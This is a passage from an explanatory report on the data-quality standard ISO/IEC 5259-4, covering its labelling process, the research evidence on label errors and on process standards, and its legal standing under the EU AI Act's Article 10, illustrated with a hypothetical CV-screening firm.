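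Clause 9 adds six roles to these stages: data planner, originator, collector, engineer, holder and user. In a small firm, one person may fill several. Only the originator has a public definition, as the party that created the data and may have rights in them. For a CV, this is normally the applicant. For a reference letter, it is the former employer who wrote it, but according to a note in the standard, the applicant it describes can also have rights. A firm that uses reference letters therefore can't settle questions about these rights by asking only the applicants.

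### Labelling

The clause on labelling runs to about four pages. According to the introduction, models that learn from labelled examples need a great many of them, and an industry has grown up to supply the labels. The committee judged this market mature enough for international standards that would help both the sellers of labelling services and their customers. The defined terms include outsourcing and cloud services, so the committee evidently had contractors in mind as well as a firm's own staff.

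Clause 8 has headings for principles and methods and then for a process in eight steps. In the CV firm they might look like this:

| Heading in the standard | What the CV firm might do |
|---|---|
| Labelling specifications | Define "suitable" in writing, with examples and a rule for career changers |
| Labelling participant roles | Name two labellers, a checker and someone to settle disputes |
| Labelling tools or platforms | Choose software that hides each recruiter's answers from the other |
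| Labelling task establishment | Divide the 1,000 CVs into batches of 100 |
| Labelling task assignment | Give both recruiters every batch, in different orders |
| Labelling process control | Compare their answers after each batch |
| Labelling result quality checking | Calculate kappa and recheck a sample |
| Labelling result revision | Settle disputes and correct the labels |

Following the steps in this order would probably have revealed the disagreement over career changers early. The recruiters would have differed on ten or so CVs in the first batch of 100, and the firm could have amended the instructions before they read the other 900.

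The list of abbreviations gives a clue to how the committee expected organisations to check labels. It includes AQL, for acceptance quality limit, a term from factory inspection. An inspector takes a sample from a batch, counts the defects and accepts or rejects the whole batch by a rule fixed beforehand. Under the sampling tables in common industrial use, a limit of 2.5% for a batch of 1,000 means checking 80 items and accepting the batch if no more than five are defective. A batch in which 10% of the labels were wrong would still pass about one time in six. The method is cheap and easy to write into a contract with a labelling company, and the customer can choose a stricter limit or a larger sample. (The same list misspells JPEG as "JPEC", and the error went into the European draft with everything else, as identical adoption requires.)

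Factory inspection assumes that the inspector can recognise a defect. An inspector can see that a photograph of a dog has been wrongly labelled "cat", but an applicant's suitability is partly a matter of judgement, and the senior recruiter who rechecks the labels may share the prejudices of the two people who made them. If all three mark applicants down for career gaps, kappa and accuracy will both be high. The firm could compare the labels with job performance, but only for the applicants it hired.

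The standard treats labelling and annotation under separate headings, although many people use the words interchangeably. *Annotating data*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes annotation as assigning labels, by hand or with software. The standard's definitions suggest that its annotation headings cover more detailed marking. These definitions include the bounding box, a rectangle around an object, and "stand-off annotation", which is kept in a separate file so that the original data stays unchanged. For a CV, "suitable" would be a label, while a mark showing where the work history begins and ends would be an annotation.

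Three of the seven terms that the standard itself defines (bounding box, segmentation and key-point) come from work with images. The process seems to suit CVs well enough, but a firm that works with text will find fewer of its terms defined.

### Learning without labels, and learning from rewards

The description so far applies to *supervised learning*, in which every training example has a label. The standard also covers three other kinds of machine learning, as well as ordinary data analysis.

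| Method | What the CV firm would use it for | What changes in the data work | Where the standard covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Predicting "suitable" or "unsuitable" | Every training CV needs a label | Clauses 7 and 8 |
| Unsupervised learning | Grouping similar CVs | Training needs no labels | Clause 7 |
| Semi-supervised learning | Predicting suitability from a few labelled CVs and many unlabelled ones | The firm must check labels that a model produced | Clauses 7 and 10 |
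| Reinforcement learning | Learning whom to invite from the results of past invitations | The firm records decisions and outcomes | Clause 11 |
| Analytics | Reporting which qualifications applicants have | The firm cleans and summarises data without training a model | Clause 12 |

In *unsupervised learning*, the program looks for patterns without labels, so the recruiters' disagreement would not affect the training. Gaps and duplicates matter more, since a program that groups CVs by similarity may put the 30 without a work history together just because they share that gap. CNIL points out that annotation can still provide data for validating a model of this kind. The firm could check whether the groups correspond to anything the recruiters recognise.

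*Semi-supervised learning* would appeal to a firm that has another 9,000 CVs and no money to label them. In one common version, the firm trains a model on the 1,000 labelled CVs, uses it to label the rest, and then trains a second model on all 10,000. If the first model is wrong about one CV in ten, it adds 900 wrong labels, nine times the number of CVs that the recruiters disputed. The errors also follow a pattern, because the model applies whatever it learned about career changers to all of them. The quality of the small labelled set therefore matters more here than in ordinary supervised learning. Clause 10 covers all six stages again for this method in little more than a page, so it can't add much detail.

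*Reinforcement learning* departs furthest from the labelling process. The program makes a decision, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts. The data consist of situations, decisions and results, and many of them do not exist until the program is running. This is probably why Clause 11 has a heading for data recording that appears nowhere else in the standard. A program that chooses whom to interview might receive a reward when an interview goes well. It gets no reward or penalty for the people it did not invite, so the firm would need to record who they were and perhaps invite a few of them anyway. The reward needs as much care as a label would, because if interviewers give higher marks to people like themselves, the program will learn to choose such people.

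The section on *analytics* is about three pages long, longer than the one on reinforcement learning. Its headings include loading, storage, cleaning, transformation and aggregation, the usual steps for turning records into a report. Aggregation can hide faults in the data. If a report gives average work experience as eight years, a reader can't tell whether the 30 CVs without a work history were counted as zero or left out.

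None of the headings mentions large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their developers combine several of these methods, training a model first on huge amounts of unlabelled text, then on examples of good answers, and often with rewards as well. They would have to gather the relevant advice from several clauses.

A firm that sorts CVs today might well use such a model instead of training its own. It would not control most of the training data and might be unable to inspect them. But ISO/IEC 5259-4 also covers evaluation data, and the firm would still need CVs with reliable labels to check the model's choices. Its 1,000 CVs would become test data, and the recruiters' disagreement would still matter because the firm could not tell the model's mistakes from labelling mistakes on the 100 disputed CVs.

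## Do standards of this kind improve data?

Nobody seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 5259-4 improves data. As of early December 2026, no known study had compared the data of organisations that follow the standard with that of organisations that don't. Researchers do use the ISO/IEC 5259 series in other ways. For example, *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on collecting data for machine learning in vehicles, takes its definition of data quality from the series.

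The closest evidence to a test covers the series' quality measures, not the process in Part 4. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners hardly use these measures because the text doesn't specify how to calculate them. For example, it defines syntactic accuracy as the share of values that are syntactically accurate, but gives no rule for deciding which values are. All six balance measures listed in the paper concern images, so a firm checking a dataset of CVs would have to devise its own. The paper's evidence on use comes largely from surveys of data quality software, which may miss some of the ways firms use the measures.

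The remaining evidence is indirect. The standard can help only if errors in data harm models and a written process changes how people handle data.

### Do errors in the data harm the model?

Errors in test data can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports wrong labels in the test sets of ten datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models. An algorithm picked out doubtful labels, and five online workers checked each one, except in two very large datasets, where they checked a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the doubtful labels were wrong. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the test sets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These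 are minimum figures, because nobody rechecked the labels that the algorithm had passed.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two image datasets used as case studies. However, if the share of mislabelled test images in ImageNet rose by only 6%, a small model called ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 could still score higher on the uncorrected ones. Larger models had learned the systematic mistakes of the people who labelled the data, which raised their scores on test sets with the same mistakes.

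In training data, the kind of error matters a great deal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further for a particular task. The researchers spoiled part of the training data on purpose and then measured the results. One task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative:

| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped | Typing errors at the 40% level |
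|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Typing errors made almost no difference. Flipping 40% of the labels did serious damage, leaving Qwen2 well below the 70% it had scored before any fine-tuning. Small differences in the table mean little because the results vary erratically. For example, Llama-2 scored 95.1% with 30% of its labels flipped, which was better than with clean data.

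Few firms would have 40% of their labels wrong, so the 20% column is more realistic, and the losses there are modest. But the researchers flipped labels at random, and people's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. The paper cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random label errors but did much worse when the errors depended on the example, as they do in practice. Two recruiters who apply different rules to career changers make this more harmful kind of error.

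Models seem to tolerate more errors when they learn from plain text without labels. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) tested GPT-2 models trained on web text mixed with varying amounts of incorrect text. Even with a high proportion of errors, the models predicted clean test text only slightly worse than a model trained on correct text alone. However, their training was scaled up so that each model still saw as much clean text as before. The result therefore shows that a model can learn from good text despite added bad text if it is given more computing, but not that bad text can replace good text.

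The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) also reports mixed results. In one study it cites, low or moderate noise left language models' step-by-step reasoning largely intact. In another, wrong annotations significantly impaired in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few examples in its instructions. Each wrong example presumably matters more when there are so few. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023, and the much larger models of 2026 may be more or less tolerant of errors in data.

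Errors in the records given to a finished model can also do harm. Using a dataset of 745,380 patients, Jung and colleagues trained a model on clean synthetic records to predict which patients would fall. They then damaged the records on which it made predictions, for instance by deleting nursing notes and subtracting 100 years from some patients' ages. With clean records, the model ranked a patient who fell above one who did not about 88% of the time. This dropped to 78% when half of the entries in the affected columns were faulty, but only to 87% when 5% were, which is a more ordinary rate.

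The evidence for improving data quality is strong for labels and test sets but weak for spelling. ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers labelling and evaluation data, the two areas where the evidence is strong. But an organisation that spent its budget on correcting typing errors could meet its own targets without improving its model.

### Do certified firms do better?

ISO 9001, the best-known process standard, requires a company to define its procedures, measure the results and correct what goes wrong, but it does not set a level of quality for the product. ISO/IEC 5259-4 takes much the same approach to data. An outside auditor can certify a company to ISO 9001, which gives researchers a list of adopters to study. Their main difficulty is that the firms that apply for certificates may already be well run.

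*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) illustrates this difficulty. (ISO 9000 is the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.) The study compared 554 certified American manufacturers with uncertified ones in the same industries, using data from 1987 to 1997. Before certification, the certified firms had an average return on assets of 15.7%, against 12.7% for uncertified firms of similar size. Anyone who compared the two groups only after certification would have mistaken this existing lead for an effect of the certificate.

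Corbett and colleagues therefore also matched firms on their earlier profitability. Three years after certification, certified firms were clearly ahead of every comparison group, though the size and timing of the gain varied with the group. They cite studies from elsewhere with different results. In the Basque region, profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable as a result. One study in Brazil and another in Spain found no financial effect.

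Profit is a poor measure of quality, because a certificate can win contracts without changing anything in the factory. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, looked at a wider range of outcomes in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors increased their sales and payrolls faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This suggests that the standard helped business more than shop-floor conditions, although matching can't rule out that ambitious companies both grow and seek certificates.

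*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (2015) is closer to the question about data because it measures whether factories follow sound procedures. It uses US Food and Drug Administration inspections, which the medical device plants being inspected do not control. Plants that obtained certification early did significantly better in these inspections than matched plants without it. This is decent evidence that certified firms follow their procedures in practice, at least among early adopters, though it doesn't show how well the devices worked.

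Workplace safety is a better test of results, because accidents are easier to count than good management. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work, also relied on procedures and audits. Two studies published in 2024 reached different conclusions about it.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 matched workplaces that had no certificate. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower in the first group two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Certified workplaces were safer, but apparently not because of the certification.

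In the United States, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in injuries at certified workplaces with the change at similar uncertified ones. This method removes any safety lead that certified workplaces already had, as long as that lead stayed constant. On this comparison, certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%.

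The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A workplace has to put its procedures in order before an auditor will certify it, and Dyreborg and colleagues accept that some of the early lead may come from this preparation. If the preparation began more than two years before certification, their study would have missed its benefit. The two studies also measured different outcomes, as the American figure covers all injuries and illnesses. However, the Danish researchers found no fall in the wider group of all reportable accidents either.

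Process standards probably do change some organisations, but by less than a simple comparison suggests. The effect of ISO/IEC 5259-4 could well be even smaller, because all of these studies concern firms that an outside auditor had checked, and a firm can follow this standard without anyone checking.

### Following the steps on paper

An organisation can complete every step of a process standard and still have poor data if it holds the meetings and files the reports without changing how the data is labelled. Corbett and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some firms take the principles of ISO 9000 seriously while others do the minimum needed to pass the audit. They also cite research showing that auditors differed noticeably in how they interpreted ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, so the minimum may depend on the auditor.

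This can happen without bad faith. Jung and colleagues took a dataset about hospitals and replaced half of the values in its text columns with other values from the same columns. Five of the six completeness scores did not change, and syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, because no value was missing and every wrong one was still permissible. The sixth completeness score, which compares how often each value occurs with its frequency in clean data, fell by 0.14. A wrong label is the same type of error. "Suitable" is a permissible entry for any applicant, so a firm could truthfully report excellent scores on most of these measures even if half of its labels were wrong.

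Better measures exist, but they take longer to run. Jung and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each value made sense alongside the rest of its record, and that score fell by 0.57. At the speed they measured, checking 1,000 records would take about half a minute, but checking a table of 41 million taxi journeys would take two weeks. A language model may also be no better than a second recruiter at deciding who is suitable for a job.

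Defenders of process standards reply that documented steps make failures easier to find. A firm that measures quality throughout should catch faults earlier, when they are cheaper to correct, as Corbett and colleagues argue for manufacturing. Written procedures also remain when experienced staff leave. ISO's *Data quality*, part of a related series of standards, adds that a fault can come back if an organisation corrects only the faulty data, and that tracing the fault to its source can prevent this. The CV firm fixed a fault at its source when it added a rule on career changers to its instructions.

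The reply is sound, but it depends on someone reading the records. An outsider can calculate how often the two recruiters agreed, and ask about the cases where they didn't, only if the firm keeps both recruiters' original labels and not just the final ones. Good records therefore make it easier to correct an honest firm's mistakes and to expose a careless firm's neglect, but ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not itself provide for anyone outside the firm to read them.

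### A study that would settle it

Researchers could not simply repeat the safety studies for ISO/IEC 5259-4, because those studies relied on lists of certified workplaces and a firm can use this standard without telling anybody. Even if a list existed, better-run firms would probably be more likely to be on it, so any difference in their data might not be due to the standard. A trial that assigned firms to use the standard at random would avoid both problems.

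The researchers would recruit teams that label data for a living and give them all the same raw material, such as a large set of anonymised CVs. They would randomly assign half the teams to follow ISO/IEC 5259-4, with training, and the other half to work in their usual way. Both groups should get the same number of paid hours, because planning and documentation take time that a team could otherwise spend labelling everything twice. The standard is only worth following if it improves the data more than double labelling would.

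Experts who do not know which teams followed the standard would then relabel a random sample from each dataset. The main result would be the share of original labels they judge wrong. The researchers could also train the same model on each dataset separately and compare the scores on one carefully labelled test set.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that teams working in their usual way get 10% of labels wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between teams, and that the standard would cut the average to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of teams needed in each half is about:

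2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 2² = 98

That makes nearly 200 teams in total. If the standard halved the error rate to 5%, 16 teams in each half would be enough.

*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, a Canadian evaluation of a safety certificate, compared certified and uncertified firms and was also designed to test whether firms with higher audit scores had lower injury rates. The data trial could usefully include a similar test. An auditor would score each team's records without seeing the experts' verdict on its labels. If teams with excellent records had as many wrong labels as teams with poor ones, the quality of a team's records would not indicate the quality of its data.

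## Does following the standard prove compliance with the EU AI Act?

Following the standard does not prove compliance, because the Commission has not cited EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it therefore gets no presumption of conformity and must show in some other way that its data meet Article 10. The records it keeps while following the standard can form part of the evidence. Providers do not have to show compliance yet, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for hiring and in August 2028 for medical devices.

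### From the request to the presumption

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard cited by the Commission is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity.

Suppose an authority suspects that the CV firm's data contain too few older applicants. If the firm had followed a cited standard on data, the authority would have to show that the data break the law. Without such a standard, the firm has to show that they don't. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority with good evidence can still overturn it.

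The process begins with a request from the European Commission, which first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects. The second is the "governance and quality of datasets used to build AI systems", and the standards on it must cover every element of Article 10. The deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request. CEN and CENELEC had been working since 2023 but had reported significant delays in September 2024.

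CEN and CENELEC can base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions and obligations, and with the EU's values. The European Commission also set conditions for the form of every harmonised standard:

- It must refer to the request.
- An annex, known as Annex Z, must show which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act.
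- Where applicable, it must include objectively verifiable criteria and methods for checking compliance.

Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings during drafting but do not write the text. Outsiders see much less of the drafting. On 27 November 2026, three days after the Chinese press conference, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

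The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to cite it in the Official Journal, as it explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry.

The public can also ask the Commission for access to harmonised standards, because in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in their disclosure. A firm that wants to read EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025, an ordinary standard, has to buy it.

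### How far EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 gets

One AI standard, EN 18286:2026, has been through the whole process. It sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems, meaning the procedures and responsibilities they use to ensure they comply with the Act.

| Step | EN 18286:2026 | EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the Commission | Yes | None mentioned |
| Work by CEN and CENELEC | JTC 21 wrote the text | JTC 21 took over a finished ISO/IEC text |
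| Annex linking the text to the AI Act | Annex ZA | None |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 2026 | None |

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 states in its foreword that the work was done at the Commission's request, and refers readers to Annex ZA for the relationship with EU law. EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 has neither statement in its foreword, which is the only item in the European list of contents. The ISO/IEC text it adopts has 12 clauses and a bibliography, but no annexes.

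CEN approved EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 five weeks before the date of the June 2025 request. This doesn't show that the standard was written independently of a Commission request, because the 2023 request was in force at the time and covered the same subjects. The lack of an annex listing the legal requirements the standard covers is stronger evidence, because the Commission needs that information before it can assess and cite a standard.

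CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Journal five days later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* also calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

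By early December 2026, no further citation under the Act was known. In July, JTC 21's own dataset standard, prEN 18284, was still in development, and SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the committee's risk management standard was still a draft. Providers therefore had no cited standard for Article 10, whether European or China-led.

EN 18286 doesn't fill this gap. It supports Article 17, on quality management, and its draft covers data management in less than a page. Its legal effect is also open to some argument, because the Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17.

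So the EU did accept an AI standard in the autumn of 2026, six weeks before Fan spoke. Readers who had only glanced at that news in October could easily have thought the Chinese headlines in November were about the same decision.

CEN and CENELEC can link the European edition of an ISO standard to an EU law after they adopt the standard. The 2016 edition of EN ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, had annexes linking it to the EU's older medical device directives. CEN and CENELEC added annexes for the newer medical device regulations in 2021, and the Commission cited the amended standard in January 2022. They could likewise add an annex on the AI Act to EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 without changing the ISO/IEC text.

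The Commission might well refuse to cite the result. It thought the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and it requested a new standard instead, which became EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, so Europe now has two standards on managing AI, of which only EN 18286 carries legal weight.

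ISO/IEC 5259-4 has a similar problem with definitions. Under the series' definition, data have quality if they meet the organisation's own requirements. The draft of EN 18286 instead defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, and a note explains that this differs from ISO 9001, which also counts customers' expectations. Meeting an organisation's own requirements therefore cannot prove compliance with the law, unless the standard also obliges the organisation to take the legal requirements into account.

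### What "technical reference" could mean

The Official Journal publishes the "references" of harmonised standards, so an English reader could take "technical reference" to mean that the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 5259-4 there. The Chinese word, *cankao*, suggests something people consult, and the phrase is easier to defend in that sense.

The best argument for using the standard is that a provider can list it in the technical documentation required for every high-risk system. Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider lists the harmonised standards it applied that the Commission has cited. If it applied none, it describes how it met the requirements and lists any other relevant standards it used. As long as the Commission has cited no standard on data, every provider has to take this second route for Article 10, and EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 is an obvious standard to list.

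The draft of EN 18286 leads to the same result. It lets a provider demonstrate compliance with each requirement in any of four ways, or by combining them:

- harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions, including ones that the provider has developed internally

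EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 belongs in the third group. If the final text kept this clause, the EU's only cited AI standard expressly allows a provider to rely on documents like this Chinese-led one. However, an in-house method is equally acceptable, and whatever the provider chooses has to achieve compliance with the relevant requirement. An authority can see from the list which method the firm used, but it still has to decide whether the method was good enough.

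The CV firm's file would persuade an authority mainly through its contents. The two recruiters' original labels, the new rule on career changers and the improved kappa show that the firm found a fault and dealt with it. This evidence would be just as convincing if the firm had never heard of ISO/IEC 5259-4, though the standard might be the reason the firm kept it.

An assessor might also treat the standard as good practice. Providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when meeting the Act's requirements. The European Commission's request describes this as technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. A standard that ISO and IEC published and 34 countries' standards bodies must adopt could reasonably be described this way, although the 34 national editions are weaker evidence of acceptance than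 separate decisions would be, because they all follow from one vote. An assessor could also disagree, and no European authority or assessment body is known to have endorsed the standard for this purpose.

EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 would come closest to having legal force if a harmonised standard on data made part of it compulsory. Once that harmonised standard was cited in the Official Journal, a provider that wanted the presumption of conformity would have to follow that part. No harmonised standard is known to do this. The draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply. A mention in a bibliography would only suggest further reading.

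The Commission's request also discourages this kind of borrowing. Drafters should avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third. ISO/IEC 5259-4 has three normative references, so making it compulsory would create such a chain. A clause that only refers to another standard also may not be presented as covering the legal requirement. Drafters would therefore do better to copy the passages they want into the text of a European data standard. Much of ISO/IEC 5259-4 could reach European practice this way without its number appearing in the Official Journal.

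### Who checks a hiring system or a medical device?

The provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act reserves outside assessment for other products. Outside assessments are carried out by independent organisations called notified bodies. A new annex, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the types of AI system for which countries can designate these bodies. It covers AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, including emotion recognition, but not hiring systems.

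The CV firm therefore assesses its own system and decides for itself whether ISO/IEC 5259-4 counts as good practice. An outsider would look at its records only if an authority asked for them, most likely after the system was on sale and somebody had complained.

Medical devices are different because EU law requires a notified body to assess all but the lowest-risk ones. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment, so a manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, goes through one procedure for both laws. The notified body examines the technical documentation and can demand access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. If the data fail the Act's requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the model before applying again.

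This is a much harder test than a review of paperwork. A notified body could take 200 scans from the training set, have a radiologist relabel them and find that 30 of the original labels were wrong. The application would then fail even if the manufacturer had kept perfect records under ISO/IEC 5259-4, though those records would probably help it trace the errors to a particular batch.

The requirements for medical devices may still change. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can limit parts of the AI Act, including the data requirements, for regulated products if the existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

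For some products, the choice of standard determines who assesses compliance. The provider of a biometric system may assess it without a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Some EU product laws give manufacturers a similar option. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. A company in this position that relied on EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 for its data would have to pay for an outside assessment, even if it had followed the standard fully.

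### The deadlines, and what happens if standards are late

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026 for hiring systems and other listed uses, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. By early 2026 it was clear that most of the standards would not be ready. Parliament and the Council postponed both dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal published on 24 July 2026.

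| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | The Commission's deadline for the requested standards passes |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for hiring systems and other listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
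| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Because of the second start date, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. The high-risk duties do not apply to the CV firm's system if the firm sells it before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, unless the system is intended for public authorities.

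The first of these duties was therefore a year away when Fan described the standard as a reference for compliance assessment in the EU. Companies were preparing, and some may have used EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 to do so. But nobody could yet have used it in a conformity assessment that the Act required for a high-risk system.

The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready. If JTC 21 has not finished its standard on datasets by December 2027, providers of hiring systems will have to comply with Article 10 without one. CEN sent the draft of EN 18286 to its members in October 2025, and the Commission cited the final version a year later, after CEN and CENELEC had taken exceptional measures to speed up the work. At that pace, CEN would have to send out a draft standard on data by the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite the final version by the time the first duties begin.

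The Commission's main remedy for late standards is to adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the Act. It can do this if it has requested a standard and CEN and CENELEC have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement, and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. For datasets, the missed deadline appears to satisfy the first condition. The second depends on how soon the Commission expects prEN 18284.

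Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited harmonised standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard has no such duty. The Commission could draw on ISO/IEC 5259-4 when writing common specifications, though there is no sign that it plans to. Doing so would give the content of the Chinese-led text more legal force than its adoption by CEN and CENELEC did.

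The Commission can also give CEN and CENELEC more time, as it did when it replaced the 2023 request. The current request expires nine months before the duties for hiring systems begin, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if any of the ten subjects is still unfinished in February 2027. The Commission can't postpone the duties by itself, because Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again.

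## How much of the Act's data requirements does the standard cover?

ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers most of the data work that Article 10 of the AI Act expects of a provider, including planning, collection, labelling and checking. It is weakest on two other Article 10 requirements, that the data represent the people the system will judge and suit the place where it will operate. The standard's public text and headings mention neither, so a firm could follow every step and still fall short of the Act.

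### What Article 10 requires

Under paragraph 1, providers of high-risk systems that learn from data must use training, validation and test sets that meet the criteria in the rest of the article. For other high-risk systems, such as a program that sorts CVs by rules written by hand, only the test data must meet these criteria.

Paragraph 2 requires the provider's practices to suit the system's intended purpose and cover eight matters. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes all eight. James Davenport, of the University of Bath, convenes the JTC 21 working group writing the European standards on datasets and bias.

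Some of the eight requirements go beyond ordinary data work. The provider has to consider the original purpose of collecting any personal data. The CV firm's applicants sent in their CVs to get a job, not to train a model. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. The firm assumes that applicants whose CVs its recruiters called "suitable" would do the job well, which may be wrong. The provider must examine the data for bias too, especially where a system's output affects its later input. If the firm retrains its model on the people employers hired through the system, the model's early mistakes become new training data.

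Paragraph 3 requires the data themselves to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. On the natural reading, "to the best extent possible" softens only the last two requirements. A firm with too few CVs from women therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it did its best, although "sufficiently" leaves some room for argument. The data must also have the right statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. A provider may meet these requirements with a combination of datasets.

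Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the system, as far as its purpose requires.

Paragraph 5 used to let providers use sensitive personal data to look for bias. The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union deleted it and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. A provider may use special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must also meet six conditions. For example, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, which would apparently prevent the provider from sending it to an outside labelling company.

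Sex and age are not special categories in EU data protection law, so the CV firm can compare its labels for men and women under the ordinary rules. It would need Article 4a to do the same for disabled applicants. The amendments also extend the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as an employer that buys the firm's product, but do not require them to look for bias.

### The requirements and the clauses compared

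The table compares Article 10 with ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Only the headings of Clauses 7 to 12 are public, so the ratings have a limited meaning:

- "Covered" means that the standard deals with the same subject, though perhaps less strictly than the Act.
- "Partly" means that it deals with some of the subject, or lets the firm choose the yardstick.
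- "Absent" means that neither the headings nor the public text mention the subject. The paid text may still do so.

| Requirement | Nearest clauses | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choices, 10(2)(a) | 6.2, 7.2, 7.3 | Covered | The firm decides what data it needs and plans how to get them |
| Collection, origin and original purpose, 10(2)(b) | 7.4, 9.3 | Partly | Collection has its own clause, but no heading concerns the original purpose of personal data |
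| Preparation and labelling, 10(2)(c) | 7.5, 8 | Covered | This is the most detailed part of the standard |
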